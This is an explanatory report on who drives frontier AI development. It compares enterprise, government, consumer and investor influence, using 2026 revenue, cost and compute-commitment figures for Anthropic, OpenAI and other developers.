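# Whether business or government demand drives the development of frontier AI

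## What it means for a customer to drive AI development

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its time. Very few companies can afford to train one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the money and computing power behind AI, counted five developers at the frontier of computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Businesses rent these developers' models to write software and do accounts, and government bodies buy them as well. Individuals use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, and investors fund the developers in the hope of later profit. People disagree about which of these groups drives the development of the next model, partly because "drive" can mean several kinds of influence.

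The definition of frontier AI is relative because the frontier moves, so lawmakers who need a fixed threshold have to pick a number. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training. It also requires a state agency to reconsider that definition every year from 2027.

### How developers make a model

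The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task.

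Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Staff train it on examples from a chosen field and reward the answers that human judges prefer. They also train it on problems where a program can check the result, which suits mathematics and code. Post-training needs a moderate amount of computing and a lot of labour. According to the report, recent gains have come increasingly from this stage and from letting models compute for longer while in use, rather than from making models bigger. That shift probably gives customers more chance to influence development, since a developer can aim post-training at accounting or casual chat much more easily than pre-training.

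The developer then deploys the model by building it into a product such as ChatGPT or offering it through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests for a fee. Engineers call each use of the finished model inference. Developers keep collecting feedback and adjusting the product after release. The stages overlap, so a developer is usually serving one model while working on another.

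Creating a model and serving it to customers have separate costs. A developer pays to create a model before anyone can buy it, and that cost doesn't depend on how many people later use it. Serving costs rise with use because every request occupies chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. These figures come from accounts that became public in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

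The ratio of development spending to serving spending varies a lot between companies and years. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for development and $2.7 billion on computing to serve its models, based on press reports of the company's own projections. Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese developer, also spent more on development than on serving in the first half of 2025 ($183 million compared with $9 million).

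Whoever finances the next frontier model pays mostly for experiments and other development work, including failures, rather than for the model's final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took about 10 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12 per cent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic training data and models that were never released. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but the estimated share was below a quarter at all three companies, which differ greatly in size.

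### Who the payers are

Four groups put money into frontier AI. Enterprise customers are businesses and other organisations outside government that pay to use AI in their own work or to build products on it. They often pay by the token, a piece of text that may be only part of a word, so their bill depends on how much they use. Public-sector customers are government bodies, including the military, that buy directly or through a contractor. Consumers are individuals who subscribe or use a free version. Investors buy a claim on future profit, and they pay before there is a product to use.

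Some developers rely on a parent company instead of an investor. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI typically get their computing capacity from their parent companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

In practice, these groups overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, hold large investments in it, buy its models and sell competing ones (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A company that builds an application on a rented model counts as an enterprise customer even if all the application's users are private individuals. Developers can also earn money from consumers who pay nothing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists advertising and cloud sales among the ways Chinese AI companies earn from their models indirectly. An outsider can therefore see from a developer's revenue table who paid, but can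 tell only roughly whose demand led to the payment.

"Public demand" can mean either purchasing by the government or use by the general public. The difference matters because a defence ministry and a student with a free chatbot account want different things from a model and have different means of getting them. "Public-sector demand" is the clearer term for what governments buy, and "consumer demand" for what private individuals use.

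### Four senses of "drive"

A customer can drive AI development by paying for it. The relevant measure is how much of the customer's spending is left for development after the cost of serving that customer. One that spends heavily at a price barely above the cost of serving contributes little to the next model, even if it accounts for a large share of sales. It is also hard to tell from the accounts how much of development customers as a whole pay for. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, so sales did not cover all its costs that quarter. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion still on hand out of $141 billion raised. By that count, the company has used little of its investors' money so far, though it has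 committed to spending far more than it holds.

Setting the direction is a separate power, which a payer has when its wants decide which abilities a developer trains for and which it neglects. An investor can finance an entire training run without any view on whether the model should be better at law or chemistry. A customer with a modest budget may still influence direction by sending in exactly the kind of difficult, checkable task that a developer is looking for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know little about how developers build their most advanced models, which makes direction the hardest of these powers to observe.

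Pace means how soon the next model arrives. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in 2025, with less computing than its predecessor GPT-4.5, likely because market pressure left too little time to scale up the newer post-training methods. This is an inference by outsiders, and it concerns only the final training run; with experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more computing in total. Still, it suggests that impatient customers can lead a developer to release a model sooner but train it on a smaller scale. Sometimes demand cannot speed up development at all. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the large cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion that year, and the industry was still not buying enough computing to meet full demand. In such a market, an extra customer mostly lengthens the queue, at least until somebody builds more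 data centres.

The last power is to stop development or attach conditions to it, which doesn't require buying anything. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, and to notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Larger developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. These conditions are fairly mild, and the law does not require developers to get the state's permission before a release.

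Customers have a weaker version of the same power because they can leave. Kahn writes that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice, while the company owes much of its future computing bill regardless. Losing many customers at once would hurt Anthropic badly, but a single customer that leaves over some feature of the model takes away only its own money and doesn't stop development.

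Investors do not necessarily get a veto either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, a company organised by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters. The strategic business partners that own Anthropic stock hold mainly a class of shares without ordinary voting rights. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects the majority of the board. Other developers have different arrangements, but Anthropic's shows that a company can raise very large sums from investors who cannot direct it.

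A hypothetical case shows how four different parties can hold the four powers. Suppose a developer called Larch wants to train a new model, and a pension fund pays $3 billion for the computing. Insurers, who are Larch's best customers, set the direction, because their claims forms make excellent practice tasks and the model becomes unusually good at them. Students set the pace, because millions of them are taking up a rival's free chatbot and Larch moves its release forward from autumn to spring to keep up. The government has never bought anything from Larch, but it has the power to stop the release and forbids it until the model passes a security test.

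### The main answers

One answer is that business demand drives frontier AI development more than government demand does. Enterprise customers bring in about four fifths of Anthropic's revenue, and their bills grow as models take over more of their work, so a developer has good reason to build what they need. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* quotes Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, as saying that a new round of funding would help the company "serve the historic demand we are experiencing". Rao has an interest in describing demand as strong, but the company's sales show that the demand exists.

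Others hold that the state leads, either as a buyer or through laws and pressure that bind a developer whether or not any official uses its product. *Part II*, aiproem's newsletter piece on the business of Chinese AI, describes the state as a buyer, with government deals at the core of Z.ai's strategy.

There is also a case that consumers drive AI development. ChatGPT reached individuals directly, and the investment firm InterCapital describes OpenAI's revenue as coming mainly from consumers and Anthropic's as coming mainly from businesses. If that is right, a theory that fits one leading developer may not fit its closest rival. Consumers can also matter beyond what they pay, because a well-known product attracts investors and business customers.

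The remaining answer is that the developers' own aims, backed by investors, mainly drive AI development. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On this view, sales are a way to fund a project the founders would pursue anyway, and customers find uses for whatever it produces.

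Several of these answers can be true at once if each concerns a different power over development. Investors may fund the work while a legislature sets conditions on it and consumers speed it up. The answers conflict most directly about who sets the direction of development, because chips and staff used for one ability are not available for another.

### Pull and push

Economists describe that last dispute as one between demand pull and technology push. In demand pull, buyers' needs come first and firms aim their research at them. In the strict version, research has a "merely reactive role", a phrase from the innovation scholar Roy Rothwell that The Open University's *5.4 Market (demand) pull* quotes. In technology push, research makes something possible, a firm builds it, and buyers follow.

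A developer that trains its model on invoices because accounting firms keep asking for that is responding to pull. Push describes the case where the developer trains a more capable model to see what it can do, and accountants then discover that it reads invoices. Revenue rises by the same amount in both cases, so sales figures alone cannot show whether customer demand drove the development.

Innovation driven purely by demand or purely by technology is probably rare. In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg reviewed studies that had concluded that demand was the dominant influence, "calling forth" innovations. According to The Open University's *5.5 Third-generation innovation*, the two economists argued that technology push and demand pull were both extreme and atypical examples of a more general process of interaction. Frontier AI clearly allows such interaction,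 since developers can watch how people use one model while they train the next.

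## Who pays the leading developers

Payment is the easiest to measure of the four powers a customer can have over development, because developers keep accounts. Anthropic's accounts are the most useful. They appear in its October 2026 prospectus, which it amended on 2 November to add a third quarter, and investors can sue a company that misstates its sales in a prospectus. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from executives' remarks and from people who know what it has told investors.

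### Anthropic

Anthropic's yearly revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, according to the amended prospectus cited in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Auditors have not yet checked the 2026 accounts.

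Kahn reports that about 80 per cent of the first-half revenue, $13.1 billion, came from enterprise customers who pay by use. The underlying split is by billing method, though, not by type of customer. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, divides the nine-month revenue into $26.3 billion from consumption (79 per cent) and $6.9 billion from subscriptions (21 per cent). The consumption figure leaves out a law firm that buys seats for its staff at $25 a month each, and includes a hobbyist who spends $5 on API tokens. Business seats are probably worth much more than hobbyists' tokens, so the consumption share probably understates the business share of sales.

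Customer size gives another way to estimate the business share of Anthropic's revenue. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the twelve months to September 2026, and Sacra puts their combined spending at $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of revenue. Hardly any individuals spend that much on AI, so organisations must account for at least roughly three quarters of revenue, however Anthropic bills them. The remaining $9.2 billion or so came from about 40 million smaller customers, an average of about $230 each for the year. That is close to the price of Claude Pro, the basic subscription to Anthropic's chatbot, which costs individuals $20 a month, but the smaller customers also include small firms. The business share therefore seems to be about 80 per cent or a little more.

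Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 per cent of its nine-month revenue, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). That is roughly $8.3 billion, almost as much as its 40 million small customers paid in a whole year. No single customer supplied more than 10 per cent. The top five's share is falling, from an implied 29 per cent or so in the first half to 21 per cent in the third quarter, according to Sacra's figures.

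Anthropic is still a tiny expense for most large buyers. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay it $100,000 a year, yet Fried notes that these companies spent less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. They could pay far more if a better model took on more of their work, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to build one. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent at the end of September, meaning that existing customers were paying about nine times what they had paid a year before. Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over that year, so most of the growth probably came from customers Anthropic already had. Revenue grew despite price cuts and discounts, which Nolan reports reduced it by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

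Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where businesses can add Anthropic's models to their existing cloud bills. Anthropic apparently does not count these three companies as customers in its concentration figures. If it did, at least one of them would almost certainly have passed the 10 per cent mark. It seems to count the businesses that buy through the marketplaces instead, which makes the figures more informative about demand.

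Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its nine-month revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policies or terms of service. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, in which someone queries a model a huge number of times and uses the answers to train another. If they are right, rival developers are a substantial group of Anthropic's customers, which the split between consumption and subscriptions in the accounts doesn't show.

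It is uncertain how long these customers will stay. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who calls the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about two months of sales at its October pace.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on an anonymous source, attributes the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate customers' work. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that business revenue doubled in the quarter, consumer revenue rose 20 per cent, and each now makes up half of the total, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese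 technology site's account of a Wall Street Journal report.

Those statements are consistent. Second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion. For business revenue to double, consumer revenue to grow by a fifth and the total to reach $10 billion, about $2.5 billion of that must have come from businesses and $4.2 billion from consumers. Third-quarter revenue was then about $4.9 billion from businesses and $5.1 billion from consumers. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) puts the business share slightly higher, at more than 50 per cent. The inputs are too rounded for anyone outside the company to tell whether the share was 49 or 51 per cent.

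The speed of the change matters more than the exact share. On this arithmetic, businesses' share of OpenAI's revenue rose from about 37 per cent to about half in three months, and businesses supplied roughly three quarters of the revenue growth in that period. InterCapital's description of OpenAI as mainly a consumer company would have been accurate in the spring but was out of date by the autumn.

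About one in twelve ChatGPT users pays, based on Friar's figures of more than 100 million subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users. If all of the consumer revenue came from those subscribers, they would be paying an average of at most $17 a month each. The other 1.1 billion people use OpenAI's computing power and bring in little revenue directly, though some will later subscribe or ask their employer for an account.

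OpenAI has begun to look for another way to earn money from consumers. Sacra reports that it has tested advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, a cheap paid version. Advertisers are businesses, but they buy consumers' attention, so this revenue could reasonably count on either side of OpenAI's even split between business and consumer revenue. Advertising also makes a consumer's value to OpenAI depend on how often they open the app, whereas a subscription fee stays the same regardless of use. Anthropic does not sell advertisements, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, notes that its prospectus contains no plan to do so.

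Anthropic sells individual subscriptions at $20 to $200 a month, although the Chinese account of Friar's remarks describes it as having no consumer business. But consumers matter much more to OpenAI. They paid it about $5.1 billion in the third quarter, whereas all of Anthropic's subscribers, including firms with staff seats, paid about $3.7 billion. Anthropic's usage-based sales were about $13.2 billion, compared with $4.9 billion from all of OpenAI's business customers. Together, the two companies took in about $27 billion in the quarter, roughly two thirds of it from businesses.

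Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is recent. OpenAI's second-quarter growth of 18 per cent implies first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion, a billion more than Anthropic earned in that quarter. Anthropic moved ahead in the second quarter with $11.6 billion. Its lead began with companies. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April. Ramp's data cover only its own clients, so they are better evidence of a trend than of either company's total.

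### Google, Microsoft and Chinese developers

Google's revenue from its Gemini models is hard to separate from the rest of its income. Google can build Gemini into its search engine, Workspace office software, Android phones and Chrome browser, as Sacra points out. The Gemini app itself passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. A company that renews Workspace pays for email, storage and AI on one bill, and advertisers pay for Search, which is free to users. Even Google's accountants would need a fairly arbitrary rule to decide how much of this revenue came from Gemini, let alone from which type of customer.

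One of Microsoft's main AI customers, OpenAI, is itself a developer, so adding up AI revenue across the industry counts some money twice. When a bank pays OpenAI and OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing, the same dollars appear in both companies' sales. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* draws on OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which became public through the press. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft.

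Some Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for others to run. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American hosting companies such as Fireworks now offer it to customers who pay the host. Cursor, which makes an application that helps programmers write code, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Kimi. Moonshot's models can therefore be popular with businesses that contribute little to its revenue. Chinese developers may also have a different mix of customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The newsletter aiproem, for example, puts government deals at the core of Z.ai's strategy.

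### Run rates, resellers and hidden buyers

News reports often give a developer's run rate in place of its revenue, and the two can differ by a factor of two or more. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplying one month of subscriptions by 12, and adding the results, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). Its run rate on 31 October 2026 was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If the split between usage and subscriptions hadn't changed since September, Anthropic sold about $4.9 billion of usage in four weeks and $1.4 billion of subscriptions in a month.

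Anthropic's $81 billion figure for October is a run rate, not money it had earned in any period. It earned $33.2 billion in the nine months to September. The company cautions that the run rate is not a forecast and relies on internal data that no outsider has verified. A fast-growing company's run rate is always much larger than what it earned over the past year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* records that Anthropic ended 2025 at a run rate of $9 billion. It had earned about half that during the year. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports a figure close to the October run rate, $81.3 billion, but that is the amount the company raised from investors when it listed in November, not sales.

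OpenAI's run rate has been harder to establish. In the autumn of 2026 the press put it at about $70 billion, and in early October the Financial Times corrected its own estimate from about $68 billion to $50 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, attributes the error to a simple miscalculation and notes that the Nasdaq index fell 1.25 per cent on the news. Blake attributes part of the revision to different accounting treatment.

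The quarterly figure suggests that the correction was right. A run rate of $68 billion at the end of September would mean sales of about $5.7 billion that month. That would leave only $4.3 billion for July and August together, which is less per month than OpenAI was earning in the spring. A run rate of $50 billion would mean about $4.2 billion in September and $2.9 billion in each of the earlier months, which is plausible for a company that was growing quickly.

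Companies also differ in how they record a sale through a reseller. Suppose a bank pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud marketplace and the cloud company keeps $15. Under gross accounting, the developer records $100 of revenue and $15 of cost. Under net accounting, it records $85 of revenue. Anthropic uses the gross method for sales by its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Futurum Group argues that Anthropic's method inflates its headline figures compared with those of companies that report net.

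Gross accounting, which counts the cloud companies' fees as revenue, raises Anthropic's reported figure, but it can't explain the company's lead. Anthropic was $7 billion ahead in the third quarter. If half of its $17 billion came through marketplaces, as in the first half of the year, the cloud companies would have to keep more than four fifths of every marketplace sale to account for the gap. Gross accounting also raises the enterprise share of revenue slightly, because marketplace buyers are mostly organisations. With a 15 per cent fee, a true enterprise share of 78 per cent would appear as about 80.

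A harder problem is that the paying customer may be buying for somebody else. If an application company that makes a language-learning app for teenagers pays a developer $3 million a month for the model inside it, all of that counts as enterprise revenue, even though the users are consumers. When an employee pays for a $20 subscription and uses it at work, that counts as consumer revenue. No developer's published split corrects for either case. Application companies probably cause the larger distortion, since a single one can spend as much as 100,000 subscribers.

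Government purchases can be hidden in the same way. PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, uses Anthropic's models internally and includes them in its work for clients, according to Sacra. If one of those clients is a ministry, the ministry's money reaches Anthropic as a payment from PwC. An agency that buys through a cloud marketplace may be equally hard to identify. OpenAI's reported split has only two categories, business and consumer, so its sales to governments presumably count as business.

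### Estimating Anthropic's public-sector share

The best available indication of what governments pay Anthropic is a figure its head of public sector gave a court in March 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. He said he expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue. The share of Anthropic's revenue this represents depends heavily on which total is used.

| Anthropic total used for comparison | Amount | $500 million as a share |
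|---|---|---|
| Run rate, February 2026 | $14 billion | 3.6% |
| Run rate, March 2026 | about $19 billion | 2.6% |
| Run rate, April 2026 | over $30 billion | under 1.7% |
| Run rate, 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | 0.6% |
| Revenue earned in the year to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 1.4% |

The run rates for February to April come from Galileo Research (2026), an anonymous investment memo that collects company statements and outside estimates. Its March figure of $19 billion to $20 billion is an estimate and the weakest of the three, but it falls plausibly between the February and April figures. The last row follows from Anthropic's revenue for 2025 and for the first nine months of each year.

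March is the natural month to choose because the official spoke then, but 2.6 per cent isn't a measured share. It divides a projection of future business ($500 million) by a snapshot of current sales ($19 billion). If the official expected the money over the following year, it should be compared with that year's total, which turned out to be several times larger. He was also giving evidence in a lawsuit, where a company has a reason to describe its prospects generously to show what it stands to lose. And he spoke before anyone knew how much government business the company would lose because of the dispute.

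The October figure of 0.6 per cent has another flaw, which is that it keeps the projection for government sales at $500 million while the rest of the company's sales more than quadruple. The figure is too low if government sales grew along with the rest, and too high if they collapsed after March. The calculation gives a sense of scale but can't show which happened.

The projection may not have included government purchases through contractors and cloud providers, so the true share could be higher. But those purchases would have to be very large to change the ranking of customers. To supply even a tenth of Anthropic's October run rate, public bodies would need to spend about $8 billion a year, sixteen times what the company's head of public sector expected. By comparison, customers who broke Anthropic's rules paid it at least $1.7 billion in nine months, more than three times the annual revenue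 he hoped for from governments.

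## How expected sales raise the money for training

Businesses supply most of the leading developers' revenue, but a developer has to reserve chips for its next model long before that model earns anything. Investors make up the shortfall, and they decide how much to invest largely by estimating future sales. Expected demand can therefore matter more to development than present demand.

An AI developer's present sales support a forecast of its future sales, and investors buy shares at a valuation based on that forecast. The developer spends the money on computing capacity to train a better model. That model then has to bring in the sales that investors expected, which support the next forecast.

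### From sales to capital

Anthropic's valuation closely followed its sales in 2026. In May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts at 20.5 times its run rate at the time. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that it listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That was about 18.5 times the October run rate of $81 billion. Investors paid slightly less per dollar of sales than in May, so higher sales account for the whole rise in the valuation.

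These valuations make sense only if sales keep growing for years. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, estimated that $965 billion was a fair price if Anthropic's revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic's revenue was $35.3 billion in the year to September 2026, so it would have to grow ten- to thirteenfold. On the same assumptions, a valuation of $1.5 trillion would require 2030 revenue of roughly $540 billion to $700 billion.

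A higher valuation lets a developer raise the same sum by selling less of itself. Anthropic announced that it was selling 956 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026) and confirmed two days later that the banks running the sale had taken up their option on another 147 million (Anthropic, 2026). It raised $91.6 billion before fees by selling about 6 per cent of the company. At May's valuation, raising the same sum would have meant selling more than 9 per cent. The $81.3 billion that the press reported on the first day of trading left out the option shares and included about $2 billion of shares sold by existing holders.

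Some of Google's financing for Anthropic is contractually tied to Anthropic's sales. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Google agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion of further financing through 2030. Google can defer some of this money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls short of agreed targets.

But the loop started with investors, not sales. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. Its revenue that year was $41 million, too little to justify that spending. Investors in 2023 were betting on what the technology would become, which looks more like technology push than demand pull. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, and its investors had real sales to base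 a forecast on.

The first weak point in the loop is the forecast. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but grew by only about 46 per cent in the third. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus, that some investors had begun to discuss a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion instead of the earlier $2 trillion. Mowshowitz connects the slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. If he is right, a few disappointing models slowed sales growth, which lowered the valuation at which Anthropic could raise money for better ones. The slowdown was probably not the only cause of the lower valuation. Shares in CoreWeave and two other AI infrastructure companies fell more than 30 per cent in October, so investors were growing warier of the whole sector.

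### What Anthropic's customers paid for

Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue in the first half of 2026, $16.29 billion, was enough to cover both serving customers and research and development. The company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or about 15 cents of each revenue dollar, and $9.7 billion on research and development, or about 60 cents.

The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's entire research and development budget, including researchers' pay. Kahn describes it all as spending on computing and infrastructure, but it can't be, because Anthropic's total spending on them in those six months was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers was all computing, about $6.5 billion of computing was left for research and other uses, or 40 cents of each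 revenue dollar.

Anthropic's operating loss of $693 million implies that sales staff, administration and other costs took up about another 30 cents of each dollar it received, bringing its total spending to roughly $1.04 per dollar. Customers' payments covered nearly all of that spending, including most of the work on future models. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, points out that the 80 per cent profit margin attributed to the company leaves out the cost of training, so it is weak evidence of whether customers cover development.

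Despite its operating loss, Anthropic brought in more cash than it spent. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $3.93 billion of cash from operations and only $482 million of spending on equipment and other long-lived assets. Part of the reason is that employees take some of their pay in shares, a cost that falls on shareholders and uses no cash. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but most of that was an accounting entry for notes that convert into shares, which rose in value along with the company.

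Investors put $110.8 billion into Anthropic during the same six months, according to Parekh. The company's operations brought in more cash than they used, so it didn't need this money to pay for the models it was training at the time. The money is for computing that Anthropic has promised to buy in later years.

Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing, but this was true only in the second quarter of 2026. Tully reports revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion for that quarter, a ratio of 2.08. The ratio was about 1.4 in the first quarter and 1.82 for the first half of the year. In the third quarter it fell to 1.72, according to Sacra, which reports that Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing, evidently because it had forecast too little demand.

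A temporary discount may also have improved the second-quarter ratio. *Today's signal*, an Analytics Drift newsletter, cites a SpaceX filing as showing that Anthropic paid SpaceX a reduced rate for computing in May and June. The full rate was $1.25 billion a month, so the discount can't have saved more than $2.5 billion. Without it, the ratio would have been between 1.4 and 2.08. This uncertainty is much smaller than the change since the start of 2025, when Anthropic was spending $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue.

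Lower prices can also break the loop. If Anthropic had charged 20 per cent less in the first half of 2026 and customers had not used its models more, it would have lost about $3.3 billion in revenue, equal to a third of its research and development budget. A rival can force such a cut. OpenAI lowered its prices in the third quarter to win business customers, and Parekh expects it to consider Anthropic's published margins when setting future prices. Businesses could therefore use more AI while paying for less of its development.

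### OpenAI's customers cover less than half its costs

OpenAI relies much more on investors. It spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Customers paid it $13 billion, less than it spent on research and development alone. Early in 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, the largest private funding round on record.

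OpenAI's losses have grown since then, although more slowly than its sales. Its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The third-quarter figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of a Wall Street Journal report. Including that pay makes the loss comparable with Anthropic's.

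| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $3.3 billion | 36% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 96% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $23.5 billion | 43% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.6 billion | 97% |

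The gap between the two companies is recent. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue from customers covered about the same small share of its costs as OpenAI's did that year. Anthropic's revenue then grew fourteenfold in a year, while its computing costs grew less than fourfold. OpenAI's revenue is now growing faster than its losses, so it may also come to cover a larger share of costs, but OpenAI has further to go.

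For now, losing investors' confidence would hurt OpenAI's development much sooner than Anthropic's. If neither company could sell new shares, Anthropic could keep running roughly as it did in the third quarter on revenue from customers. OpenAI would have to draw on its savings or cut its spending by more than half. Expected sales matter to both companies, but OpenAI depends on them to fund its current work.

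### Long commitments and short contracts

Most of Anthropic's dependence on expected sales is still to come. By November 2026 it had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. These run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Customers had contracted to pay Anthropic far less. Kahn reports that the total was about $10.8 billion in June and $13.8 billion by the end of September.

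The commitments were 83 times as large as June's contracted revenue, but that ratio overstates the mismatch because the commitments cover nearly two decades and most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use without promising anything in advance. A fairer comparison is between the next year's payments and current sales. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic's October run rate was about $81 billion. Sales at that level would cover those payments and leave about $10 billion for staff and everything else, but if sales fell by 13 per cent, they would no longer cover the payments.

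Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in costs by the end of 2030, with annual costs rising after the first twelve months to an average of about $117 billion. The $131.7 billion it held in cash and short-term investments in June and the $91.6 billion from its listing would cover about half of the total. The rest has to come from customers or new investors. The company told investors in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

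Anthropic could not easily get out of most of these agreements if demand fell. Tully calculates that 70 per cent of the $630 billion of computing deals in the October prospectus were non-cancellable. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion as they deliver computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. Zinner reports that Anthropic can leave those three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach.

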